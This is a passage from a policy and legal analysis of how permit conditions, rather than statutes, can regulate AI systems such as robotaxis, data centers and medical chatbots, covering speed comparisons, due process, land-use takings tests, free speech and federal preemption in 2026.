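People who fear that AI is advancing too quickly might still welcome the delays, because a national power shortage would limit companies' computing, which could slow the training of larger models and leave more time for safety research. But a developer that tests its models thoroughly waits in the same queue as one that doesn't, and the less careful developer may be more willing to start its turbines without a permit. High collateral and payments for whole power plants also favor the richest companies, which are not necessarily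 the most responsible.

Cutting off a data center's electricity would be a poor way to control an AI system. It would stop the models only at that site, and the company can copy a trained model to another data center, possibly in another country. A site with its own turbines may not depend on the utility. Utilities normally disconnect customers for reasons such as unpaid bills or technical violations. The duty to serve would make it hard for a utility to refuse an AI company because its models behaved badly, even if the utility could judge them.

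These bodies could help more directly by sharing what they know. A utility has to know where a large data center is, how much power it has reserved and how quickly its demand will grow. Wisconsin now requires more reporting on its utility's agreements with data centers, and Washington State's legislature has considered annual reports on each facility's energy and water use. The industry objected that such detail could help competitors. A regulator with authority over AI developers could receive the figures confidentially and use them to check whether a company had left a large training site out of its safety reports. The regulator would still have to ask the company which model it was training there, because the power records would not show that.

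## Are permit conditions faster than new statutes?

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed freeway lane, and six days later California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Colorado's governor signed a general AI law in May 2024, and no company has had to comply with it yet. These cases make permits look far quicker than legislation because California was using a power it already had, while Colorado has been trying to create one.

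Agility here means how quickly a public body can change what it requires of an AI system and put the change into effect. It can be measured over four intervals:

- From problem to first rule: the time between the first public signs of a problem and the adoption of a rule that addresses it.
- From incident to changed condition: the time between a particular event and a new limit on the permit of the company involved.
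- From evidence of safety to relaxation: the time between a company showing that its system is safe enough and the agency lifting a limit.
- From decision to enforcement: the time between the adoption of a requirement and the day a company must obey it.

| Interval | Case | From | To | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem to first rule | California DMV's rules on robotaxis that block emergency crews | August 2023 | April 28, 2026 | About 32 months |
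| Problem to first rule | Colorado's insurance rule on AI, counted from its enabling statute | July 2021 | November 2023 | About 28 months |
| Incident to changed condition | Waymo on the freeways | November 5, 2026 | November 11, 2026 | 6 days |
| Incident to changed condition | Cruise's suspension | October 2, 2023 | October 24, 2023 | 22 days |
| Safety to relaxation | Waymo's 2024 expansion, from DMV to CPUC approval | January 11, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 50 days |
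| Safety to relaxation | Waymo's 2025 expansion | March 17, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 63 days |
| Safety to relaxation | Waymo's latest expansion | November 21, 2025 | August 14, 2026 | 266 days |
| Decision to enforcement | Waymo's freeway restriction | November 11, 2026 | November 11, 2026 | Same day |
| Decision to enforcement | AB 1777, California's statute on robotaxis and emergencies | September 27, 2024 | July 1, 2026 | 642 days |
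| Decision to enforcement | Colorado's general AI law | May 17, 2024 | January 1, 2027 (planned) | 959 days |

Permits are clearly faster at changing one company's terms after an incident. They have no obvious advantage in producing the first rule, and their record on relaxing limits is erratic.

The six-day figure relies on Potter's date for the incident. On November 17, KQED said only that it had happened "last week". Taken literally, that would mean the DMV acted even faster.

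### What came before the six days

The California DMV's quick decision to restrict Waymo in November 2026 followed 14 years of legal preparation. The legislature gave the department power over self-driving cars in 2012 and told it to adopt rules by January 1, 2015, but the department didn't issue its first rules for cars without a driver until 2018. It gained the power to impose partial restrictions only in April 2026, 197 days before it restricted Waymo.

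The Cruise suspension took 22 days under the older rules, so the DMV could already act fairly quickly before 2026, but it had no way to act narrowly.

The result also depends on which incident the count starts from. Waymo's cars had entered freeway construction zones on May 18, and in its statement, as quoted in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, the DMV treats the November incidents as a recurrence. The November order came 177 days after May 18. Some of that time went to an earlier attempt to fix the problem, which was reasonable to try first. But 177 days is the more relevant number for a road worker who cares only about when the cars stop driving into work zones.

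Regulators have taken much longer to tighten other conditions. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) explains a change requiring a remote operator to be available to help the police whenever a driverless car was operating. The DMV did not say how fast the operator had to answer, so a company could have staff on duty and still leave a dispatcher on hold, as Waymo did in the San Francisco blackout. The 30-second limit took effect in July 2026, eight years after the original requirement.

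### A rule revision as slow as a statute

By August 2023, robotaxis blocking emergency crews had become a prominent problem in San Francisco. The legislature and the DMV both responded, so the case is a fair test of which route is faster.

The governor signed AB 1777 after about 13 months, while the DMV took about 32 months to adopt its revised rules. The 30-second limit and AB 1777's main duties both took effect on July 1, 2026, too late to help San Francisco during the December 2025 blackout. Part of the statute's 642-day delay was probably deliberate, since companies had to set up emergency lines and the DMV had to write the details.

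The DMV's revision was slow even after the department published a draft in August 2024. The department gave formal notice on April 25, 2025, took comments until June 9 and held a hearing in San Francisco the next day (California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text*, 2026). A second comment period, on a revised text, closed on December 18 (FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*), and a third ran from January 21 to February 5, 2026 (California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*). The department adopted the rules on April 28, 368 days after the formal notice.

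The three comment periods lasted 45, 15 and 15 days, about a fifth of the total time. The department spent most of the rest reading comments and redrafting. Public comment created some of that work, but shortening the comment periods would have saved only a few weeks.

The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, was not much quicker. It adopted its bulletin on AI in December 2023 and began trying out a common set of examination questions in March 2026, about 27 months later. The delay was less serious than it looks because states could already examine insurers. The NAIC did not have to wait for a legislature, but it needed the time to draft questions and get a large group of regulators to agree on them.

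An agency can also leave a power unused for years. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on driverless trucks in September 2023, saying the authority the DMV had held since 2012 was enough. The DMV took another 31 months to lift its own ban on testing them. A truck company must now drive a million test miles before it can start commercial service, so the wait for commercial service continues.

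An agency can act quickly if it already has the necessary power, but otherwise it has to wait for a legislature. The DMV could take Waymo off the freeways at once, but it cannot fine the company for running a red light. Austin's school district had videos of cars passing its buses, but it had no permit that it could change in response.

### Colorado's general AI law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 was the first broad American state law on AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending, housing and medical care. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those businesses also had to assess the effects of the systems they used and tell people when AI played a substantial part in a decision. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024, but told legislators he had serious reservations and asked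 them to improve it before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

Legislators could not agree on how to amend the law, and a bill to do so failed in the spring of 2025. In a special session that August, they only postponed its start to June 30, 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, due to start on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and focuses mainly on telling people about automated decisions, letting them correct wrong information, and letting them request human review.

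If this date holds, Colorado will have taken two years and seven months to get from its first decision to an enforceable duty, and that duty will differ from the one it first chose. Businesses had to prepare for three successive start dates and two laws.

The same state's insurance department took about 28 months to turn its 2021 statute into a first rule, which covered only life insurers, and another 23 months to extend the rule to car and health insurance. That is not fast, but the department put binding duties into force and then widened them without going back to the legislature. The general law covered many more industries at once, so many more lobbyists had a reason to fight it.

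Some statutes move faster. Illinois's law on AI in therapy took effect as soon as the governor signed it in August 2025. The law was narrow, and the state already had a department that licensed therapists and could enforce it.

### Waiting for permission

The DMV's approval of a new area means it is satisfied with the cars' safety there. The time from that approval until the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) lets the company charge for rides is therefore a rough measure of how quickly evidence of safety leads to fewer limits. The measure is rough because the CPUC considers passengers' safety rather than driving.

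The wait for the latest expansion was more than four times as long as either of the two before it, and Waymo was responsible for part of it. According to the dates in the California Public Utilities Commission's decision letter, Waymo took 68 days to submit its revised passenger safety plan, compared with eight and nine days for the earlier expansions. The agency's review then lasted 198 days, up from 42 and 54. Staff asked Waymo for more detail after 93 days, Waymo answered in 14, and approval took another 91.

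The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in its commentary *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026) that the commission had acted "fairly rapidly by state bureaucratic standards", but the commission was slow by its own standards. The request was larger than the earlier ones, covering 12 more counties and a new vehicle, but the staff applied the same requirements.

Delay leads to more crashes if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. R Street cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety report from July 2026, which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. If that held in San Diego and Sacramento, some people probably crashed during the wait who would otherwise have been riding in a Waymo. The number is probably small, since a new service starts with few cars and some of its customers would have taken the bus.

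Relaxing a restriction quickly can also be a mistake, because speed is good only if the evidence for relaxing it is sound. Waymo's freeway rides began returning 72 days after the May incidents, and 99 days after that its cars were in a closed lane again.

Officials also have stronger reasons to tighten permit conditions than to relax them. If a robotaxi kills a road worker after the DMV ignored a warning, people will blame the DMV, but nobody can identify the people who crashed because an approval took 198 days instead of 54. A legislature could partly correct this by giving agencies a deadline for answering a complete application, as Britain does when a local authority must consent to a driverless service.

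### Evidence from twenty jurisdictions

Most of these cases come from California, where the permits are unusually well developed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) offers a wider comparison. It covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, chosen because they write rules on AI but have no frontier developer. That excludes the United States and China.

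Five researchers searched laws, guidance, national strategies and pending bills between June 8 and July 30, 2026. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded who had to do what under each provision, whether the provision was binding, and when a completed search found nothing. A language model proposed many of the classifications, and a researcher checked each against the original text.

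The search produced 101 documents containing 382 provisions. Twenty-five of the documents, with 97 of the provisions, each governed a single sector such as finance, health or elections. Financial regulators had issued only guidance, but 15 of their 21 provisions came from bodies that could enforce their expectations through existing powers. The AI guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates comes closest to a permit condition. It is not formally binding, but an expert told the researchers that a bank would risk its license by ignoring it.

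Sector bodies have sometimes acted while general AI laws were stalled. Brazil's general AI bill dates from 2023 and is still in committee, but in 2025 the council that governs the country's courts adopted a binding resolution requiring them to report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. Korea, by contrast, passed a general AI statute in January 2025 and had the detailed decree in place a year later.

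One interviewee, an expert on Chilean regulation, thought that authorities who know their own sector keep up with the technology better than a legislature can. The interviewee's example was a recommendation from Chile's consumer agency that businesses be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. Chile's general AI bill, introduced in 2024, has stalled. The interviewee accepted that governing through sector authorities has a democratic deficit.

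This is suggestive, but it is one person's judgment about one country. Schwab and colleagues give no dates or counts to show how fast the chatbots changed, and a consumer agency's recommendation is not a license condition. They interviewed people about only three countries and relied on written expert checks for the rest. They also chose their sample for variety and warn against generalizing from it.

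The study did not measure speed. It recorded what the rules required in mid-2026, not what regulators and companies did in practice. Its conclusion that sector rules gain "enforceability and speed at the cost of reach" is well supported on reach, because only four of the 97 sector provisions involved examining the underlying model itself, and regulators could enforce none of those four. The claim about speed is a plausible inference from regulators' existing relationships with the firms they supervise.

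### Less debate in exchange for speed

The Chilean expert's concession points to a serious objection, which is that an agency can change a permit after private talks with one company, whereas legislators debate in public, vote under their own names and face elections. Cruise's 2023 agreement to halve its fleet and Utah's agreement with Doctronic both came out of such talks. Utah's medical board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the pilot had begun.

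Driverless trucks in California show how much an agency can decide through its permit power. Labor groups had supported legislation to restrict or ban the trucks, and the legislature passed a bill that would have required a trained person on board. The governor vetoed it, and the DMV later opened the roads to driverless trucks by regulation. Voters did elect the governor, and the legislature could have tried to override the veto. But a motor vehicle department ended up going against the elected legislature's vote on a question that affects truck drivers' jobs as well as safety.

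Defenders of permits answer that agencies hold hearings. The California DMV's June 2025 hearing drew manufacturers, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transportation agencies, according to the agency's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. An ordinary bill might get less detailed scrutiny.

Agencies usually hold hearings when they write general rules, but people often don't notice an issue until it affects their own street. San Diego's transit agency faced this problem when it protested Waymo's expansion. The California Public Utilities Commission had settled the main rules in 2020, when San Diego had no robotaxi service, and its staff approved the expansion without waiting for the outcome of the commission's new policy proceeding.

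Negotiating with one company at a time also risks unequal treatment. An agency may give a friendly applicant easier terms, or be harsher with a company that has embarrassed it. In California the difference between a general rule and an individual order is sometimes small, because so few companies are involved. According to a paper from the California Assembly Transportation Committee, only "one or two" companies had a current deployment permit, so a rule for commercial robotaxis applied mostly to Waymo.

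Publishing the orders would help, since a rival could compare its own terms with Waymo's and ask for an explanation of any differences. This remedy is weaker in California than it should be, because the deployment rules do not require the DMV to publish its restrictions.

Companies lose some ability to plan. Waymo's permission to sell rides in its new territory included freeways, but the DMV withdrew freeway access 89 days later. A company deciding where to build a depot would reasonably want more certainty. But Colorado's businesses had little certainty either, and they had no way to know which version of the law would survive. Waymo at least knew that another construction-zone incident could lead the DMV to withdraw its freeway access.

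Appeals protect companies better than they protect everyone else. Waymo can demand a prompt DMV hearing on its restriction, while outsiders have had some access to review at the CPUC. After CPUC staff approved Waymo's 2024 expansion, several opponents asked the full commission to review the decision. It did, and upheld the approval 111 days later.

An agency should be able to impose an urgent permit condition, such as keeping driverless cars away from road crews, without first holding a hearing. But after a few months the emergency has passed, and the public has a fair claim to see the evidence and comment on whether to keep, change or lift the restriction. California already treats emergency regulations somewhat like this. They normally lapse after 180 days unless the agency completes the ordinary rulemaking process or readopts them. An automatic lapse would be risky for permits, because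 a company could wait for a slow agency to miss its deadline. It would be safer to keep the restriction in force and require the agency to publish its evidence and take comments within 180 days.

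## What legal limits bind permit conditions?

An agency may be able to impose a permit condition quickly, but a court can strike it down. The permit holder may argue that the agency lacked the power to impose the condition or gave no fair chance to respond. It may also argue that the condition takes property or restricts speech, or that federal law has displaced it. The agency will usually win if it has a broad statute and evidence of a local danger, but will often lose if it uses the permit to pursue an unrelated goal, even a good one.

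### Authority and reasons

An agency can demand only what its enabling statute allows. California's legislature told the DMV to set the testing, equipment and performance standards it considers necessary for self-driving cars to operate safely on public roads. Keeping Waymo off the freeways after its cars entered work zones fits easily within that power. Requiring Waymo to retrain taxi drivers would not, because the loss of taxi jobs does not make Waymo's cars more dangerous.

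Many disputes arise where the statute is vague. For 40 years, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in 2024, so federal judges now decide for themselves what a federal statute means. State courts follow their own rules, and some still give weight to a state agency's reading. Agencies in those states have more freedom than federal agencies to write unusual conditions on AI.

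The agency also has to connect its evidence to its decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court set aside the federal vehicle safety regulator's decision to drop a requirement for automatic seatbelts or airbags. The regulator had explained its doubts about the seatbelts, but not why it had rejected a rule requiring airbags alone. State courts apply similar standards to permits. The DMV can easily explain why incidents in freeway work zones justify a freeway ban, but it would have had much more trouble using them to justify a ban on carrying children.

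Antitrust law also limits professional boards. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, told non-dentists to stop selling teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that such a board can face federal antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises it. A board of practicing doctors that banned AI prescribing on its own initiative would face the same risk. It could reduce that risk by getting a state official who does not compete with the AI to review the ban.

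### Hearings and emergency suspensions

The Constitution's guarantee of due process protects a license once somebody holds it. Georgia moved to suspend the driver's license of an uninsured minister after a child rode a bicycle into the side of the minister's car. State officials refused to consider whether the minister was at fault. The Supreme Court held in 1971 that they had to consider fault before suspending the license.

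Courts decide how much procedure a permit holder is due by weighing the holder's stake, the risk of a wrong decision and the public interest in acting quickly. In an emergency, an agency may therefore suspend a permit first and hold the hearing afterward. Federal law requires a federal agency to warn a license holder in writing and allow time to comply before suspending the license, unless the violation was willful or public health or safety requires faster action.

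A hearing held after a suspension must still come promptly. New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of the trainer's horses failed a drug test. In 1979 the Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but found the law unconstitutional as applied because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterward. California's rules seem to meet this requirement, since the DMV must hold a hearing within 21 days of a company's request.

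A company's objection that the DMV both accuses it and judges the case would probably fail on its own. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed Wisconsin's medical board to investigate a doctor and then decide whether to suspend the doctor's license, because there was no evidence that the board was actually biased.

These protections depend on what the state has promised. Doctronic has hardly any claim to a hearing, because Utah can end its agreement at will. A data center developer is in a much stronger position. In many states, a developer who has built in reliance on a valid permit gains a right to keep using the building on the original terms. The city can then tighten those terms only for a strong reason, such as a nuisance. A city that expects to need stricter noise limits later should use the first permit to reserve the power to impose them.

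### Epstein's objection to permits

A condition can satisfy all these procedures and still be a form of extortion. Epstein described this danger in *The Permit Power Meets the Constitution* (1995). Without a permit system, a government that wants to stop a harmful activity must prove the harm in court, and the owner can continue in the meantime. A permit requirement makes the owner wait for approval, so an official can block the activity by doing nothing, which Epstein called "a complete inversion of the proper distribution of power".

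Waiting costs the applicant money, so an official can demand something unrelated to the project in exchange for approval. A month's delay can cost a large AI data center well over $100 million in revenue. If the city council asked for a $20 million library before scheduling a vote, it would make sense for the company to pay. That payment would give residents no protection from the data center.

Biber and Ruhl conceded the risk of abuse but considered most of Epstein's critique an "incomplete caricature" of how permitting works. They argued that general permits would relieve many of his concerns. An official who must apply the same published terms to everyone has little room to bargain with individual applicants.

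For AI, this reply works best where agencies already know the risks. A large-load tariff sets in advance what every data center must pay. Nobody could have written equally precise terms for the first AI system to renew prescriptions, so Utah negotiated terms with the company. Individual bargaining is hardest to avoid with the newest systems, because officials understand their risks least.

Epstein's alternative also has a serious weakness when the company holds the evidence. If California had to prove in court that a driverless car was dangerous before limiting its use, a company that had tested very little would have an advantage, because the state would have few results to use against it. And a lawsuit that succeeds after a car has killed a road worker can't prevent that death. Making the company show that its system is safe seems right for activities like this, as long as the conditions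 relate to the danger.

Even a related concession can come from improper pressure. When the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, the request addressed a real safety problem, but the threat of a full suspension made it hard to refuse. Epstein distrusted this type of bargain. The DMV's new power to impose partial restrictions openly is a better way to get the same result.

### The Supreme Court's tests for land-use conditions

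In land-use cases, the Supreme Court has tried to prevent this type of bargaining. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to replace a beachfront bungalow with a larger house. The commission would approve it only if they let the public walk across their part of the beach. It said the house would block the view of the ocean from the road, but a path for people already on the beach would not improve that view. The Court required an "essential nexus", meaning the condition must address the harm that would have justified refusing the permit.

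*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much a city can demand. When the owner of a plumbing supply store in Oregon wanted to enlarge it, the city demanded land for flood control and a bicycle path. The city had shown a connection, since a bigger store would bring more traffic and a bicycle path might reduce it, but it had found only that the path "could" offset some of the extra trips. The Court required the city to show "rough proportionality" between its demand and the project's effects.

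In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court held that a government cannot avoid these tests by asking for money or by denying the permit when the owner says no. A Florida water agency had told a landowner to shrink a project or pay to improve public wetlands several miles away. The owner refused, and the agency denied the permit.

In the most recent case, *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a California county required a landowner to pay $23,420 toward road improvements before putting up a manufactured home. The county's elected board had set the fee by a general schedule. The justices unanimously held that conditions set by a legislature are not exempt from the tests. They left open whether a fee that covers a class of projects needs a separate justification for each property, which matters to a city that wants to charge data centers a standard fee.

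### Three demands on one data center

Suppose a city offers a 200-megawatt data center a conditional use permit with three conditions. Noise from the site must not exceed 50 decibels at the nearest home at night. The developer must pay the city $60 million for a new substation. The company must run safety tests on every AI model it trains there and send the city the results before releasing the model.

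The noise limit is the easiest to defend. It takes neither land nor money, so the *Nollan* and *Dolan* tests do not apply. The city needs only some evidence for the number, such as measurements from similar sites, and a zoning law that lets it protect neighbors. The city could still lose if it set the limit below the street's existing noise level, because no design could meet that limit.

The substation payment is a demand for money, so it has to meet both tests. The connection is clear, since the data center needs the power, but the amount is more doubtful. If the substation can deliver 300 megawatts, the data center needs two-thirds of its capacity, which suggests a share of $40 million. To justify the other $20 million, the city would have to show that no other customer was likely to use the remaining capacity, or promise refunds as others connected.

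The developer would have a weaker case if a utility charged the same $60 million under an approved tariff. *Koontz* does not apply to taxes and user fees, and a charge for electrical service looks much more like a user fee than a price for zoning approval. The developer could still argue to the utility commission that the charge was unreasonable. A city that wants a data center to pay for the grid should therefore leave the charge to the utility and the commission.

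The safety tests would cost the company money, but the city would not receive any of it, and courts usually treat the cost of obeying a safety rule differently from a demand for payment. The company might object that the results contain trade secrets, which the law protects as property, but a 1984 Supreme Court ruling weakens that objection. The Court held that the federal government could require a pesticide maker to submit its test data in return for registration, if the maker knew in advance how the government might use them.

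The city would probably lose for the simpler reason that zoning statutes give it power over the use of land. A model that deceives its users does so wherever they live, and training it in another county would not make it behave better. If the city instead demanded $5 million for an AI testing fund, the demand would probably also fail the *Nollan* test, because the payment would not reduce any harm the building causes.

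A narrower testing condition might survive. If AI software controls the site's gas turbines or batteries, a mistake could start a fire next door. The city could reasonably ask for proof that the software shuts the equipment down safely.

A state legislature could also authorize another agency to require tests of the models themselves. California's DMV already requires a safety case for driving software, which it can do because its statute concerns the safety of the cars.

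### Conditions on what software says

Conditions on a chatbot raise a free-speech problem that conditions on a car do not. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official approval before speech. They are also suspicious of rules that depend on the content of speech, and the government must usually show that such a rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. It cannot avoid this test by making silence on a subject a condition of a license.

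Professionals keep their First Amendment protection for speech when the state licenses them. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics tell patients about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection. But it still allowed states to require some factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a professional's own services, and to regulate professional conduct that only incidentally involves speech.

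A rule against renewing opioid prescriptions should withstand a legal challenge, because a renewal gives a patient access to a drug. Doctronic's duty to tell patients they are dealing with AI should too. Illinois's ban on AI therapy is more vulnerable, since a therapy chatbot provides almost nothing but speech. The state would have to defend the ban as a limit on unqualified treatment.

Courts also have not settled whether an AI system's output counts as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Companies can argue in response that people choose what a model is trained to produce and that users have a right to receive information.

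A Minnesota case could clarify this. The state banned AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law restricts speech based on content. The Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free-speech claim, and the company appealed the same day.

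xAI has also challenged a California law on the disclosure of training data, and that case is on appeal too, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Both cases concern statutes, but a permit that imposed the same duties would face the same arguments. Until the appeals courts rule, an agency is on firmer ground if it limits what an AI system may do than if it limits what the system may say.

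### Federal law on vehicles and insurance

The federal government has set vehicle safety standards since the 1960s, while the states license drivers and write traffic laws. Once a federal standard is in force, a state cannot have a different standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. California therefore cannot set a different brake standard for ordinary cars, though it can still revoke the license of a driver who brakes too late.

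Driving software blurs this line because it is part of the vehicle and also does the driving. California's permits have survived partly because no federal standard yet covers how well a car must drive itself. If NHTSA adopted one, existing law could displace some of California's requirements, even without a new preemption clause from Congress. The dispute would be over whether a particular permit condition covered the same aspect of performance as the federal standard.

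Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute does not override a state's insurance laws unless it specifically concerns insurance. If Congress passed a general AI law that didn't mention insurance, state insurance departments could probably keep examining insurers' models. State rules on medicine have no comparable protection, so the Utah pilot could end if the FDA decided that Doctronic's AI was an unapproved device.

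The insurance statute does not protect states from every challenge. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that an insurance law must still give people and companies equal protection of the laws. This could matter for Colorado because of an argument the Justice Department has made against the state's general AI law.

### Federal threats in December 2026

Congress has considered several bills that would change these limits, and the president has tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order. Only some of these measures would affect permits.

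| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it reach permit conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act | A House subcommittee sent it on by 12 votes to 11 in February, but it has not become law | Yes. It could stop a state from refusing a first permit, though perhaps not from restricting or revoking one |
| Trucking provisions of the BUILD America 250 Act | A House committee approved the bill in May, but the full House never voted on it | Yes, for heavy vehicles, if a federal agency rules against the state's requirement |
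| Executive order on state AI laws | In force since December 2025 | Not directly. It supports lawsuits and funding threats, so far aimed mainly at AI statutes |
| General federal AI bills | None has become law | Only if the final text overrides state rules broadly enough to include permits |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) covers both robotaxis and private cars. If a manufacturer has developed a safety case for a vehicle, a state could not prohibit the manufacturer "in whole or in part" from selling it or introducing it into interstate commerce. The manufacturer would certify the safety case itself and show it to federal regulators only on request. The bill preserves state power over traffic laws, registration, inspections, congestion and insurance, but does not list permits to operate among the preserved powers.

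The effect on California is therefore uncertain. Refusing a company's first deployment permit might count as keeping its cars out of interstate commerce. But Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* notes that states might still control vehicles already in use, for instance by revoking an operating license. On that reading, the DMV could have kept Waymo off the freeways in November. But it might also have to admit a new company whose safety case it found unconvincing, and so lose the main advantage of a permit, which is that the agency can act before anybody gets hurt.

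The bill would also stop states from demanding their own reports on serious crashes, including those in which someone dies, someone goes to the hospital, or an airbag inflates. Companies would instead report these crashes to a national database, usually within 30 days, and state agencies could see the data. California would lose some of its information about crashes, but it could apparently still ask about warning signs, such as cars entering a closed lane without hitting anything, because the ban covers only crashes.

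Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* describes a narrower approach for trucks. The bill's rules cover vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds and vehicles that carry many passengers or hazardous materials, so they leave out most robotaxis. A manufacturer would have to certify, with a safety case, that its automated truck was at least as safe as one with a human driver.

State rules would be preempted under the trucking bill only if federal regulators ruled against them. Existing law lets the Department of Transportation override a state truck safety rule that is stricter than the federal one if the state rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with the federal rule, or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. The bill would clarify that this power extends to automated trucks. A trucking company could not use the provision to sue California directly, but would have to persuade the federal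 truck safety agency to rule against the state.

California's requirement of a million test miles for heavy trucks would be an obvious rule to challenge. The state could reply that long testing improves safety, but a company might show that miles driven in Texas are equally good evidence, since California already accepts some out-of-state miles. An order restricting one company after an incident would be harder to challenge, because the provision covers state laws and regulations, and such an order may be neither.

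Federal regulators have rarely used this power. In 2018 they used it against California's rules on meal and rest breaks for truck drivers, and an appeals court upheld the decision partly because of *Chevron* deference. Sidley points out that a similar decision would be harder to defend without that deference.

The committee vote on the BUILD Act was 62 to 2, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite that title, the full House neither debated nor voted on the bill, as Davis (2026) points out in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*. Davis, who writes for a transportation advocacy group, thought in November that a vote was unlikely before the new Congress in January, when all unfinished bills die and their sponsors must start again.

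Congress has meanwhile extended the current transportation programs to December 11 (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). The new deadline gives supporters another chance to attach provisions, but major new preemption rules would be a surprising addition to a short extension. The Democrat likely to lead the House transportation committee next year wants to use the BUILD Act as a starting point, so its trucking provisions may well return. The SELF DRIVE Act has a harder path. In June, Peters and colleagues wrote that the parties on the committee responsible for it had not reached agreement.

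### The executive order and its lawsuits

President Trump signed the order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains that the order does not itself preempt or repeal any state law, because it only directs federal agencies. The order has led to a Justice Department team whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws. It could also lead to new conditions on federal funding, which might persuade a state to drop a rule that no court would have struck down.

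The Justice Department memo that created the team lists unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce among its grounds for suing. That argument looks weak against most permits, because a state that decides which cars may use its freeways, or who may prescribe to its residents, is regulating activity within its borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on how pigs must be housed if their pork is sold in the state, even though nearly all the farms were elsewhere.

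The team's first target was Colorado's general AI law. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), xAI sued the state in April 2026 and the federal government joined the case, its first intervention against a state AI law. The Justice Department argued that the law denied equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups but exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity.

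A court order on April 27 paused Colorado's AI law (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). The narrower law that replaced it drops many of the disputed provisions, which may leave the court with little or nothing to decide, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. But xAI's lawsuit could still delay the replacement's start in January, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The case was still going in late October (Addicting Info's explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?*).

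The lawsuit challenged a general statute, not a permit. But Colorado's insurance law also requires companies to look for unequal outcomes, and an insurer that breaks the rules issued under it can lose its certificate of authority. The Justice Department could try the same equal protection argument against that law, and the McCarran-Ferguson Act would not block it. Colorado could reasonably respond that the law allows differences that reflect real insurance risk. No such lawsuit appears to have followed.

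The dispute over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi did concern an actual permit, which the company lacked. In its failed attempt to have the NAACP's lawsuit dismissed, the Justice Department also argued that enforcing federal law is ultimately the job of the executive branch, not private groups (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). A win for the department would have weakened permits without preempting any state rule. The duty to get an air permit would have remained, but residents could not have enforced it when officials chose not to.

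The order has not deterred states, which were regulating AI more and more six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### Would a federal AI law reach permits?

Congress can block state AI laws, which an executive order cannot do, and it came fairly close in 2025. The House passed a 10-year ban on enforcing these laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Greenberg Traurig, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework*, 2025). The ban would have covered any state law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, with exceptions for rules that made AI easier to deploy and for general laws that treated AI like comparable technology.

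California's driverless car permits would probably have fallen within that ban, because they apply only to automated vehicles and make them harder to deploy. A noise limit for all large buildings would still have been allowed. The state could still have suspended the license of a human who drove into a closed freeway lane, but it might have been unable to restrict software that did the same thing in thousands of cars.

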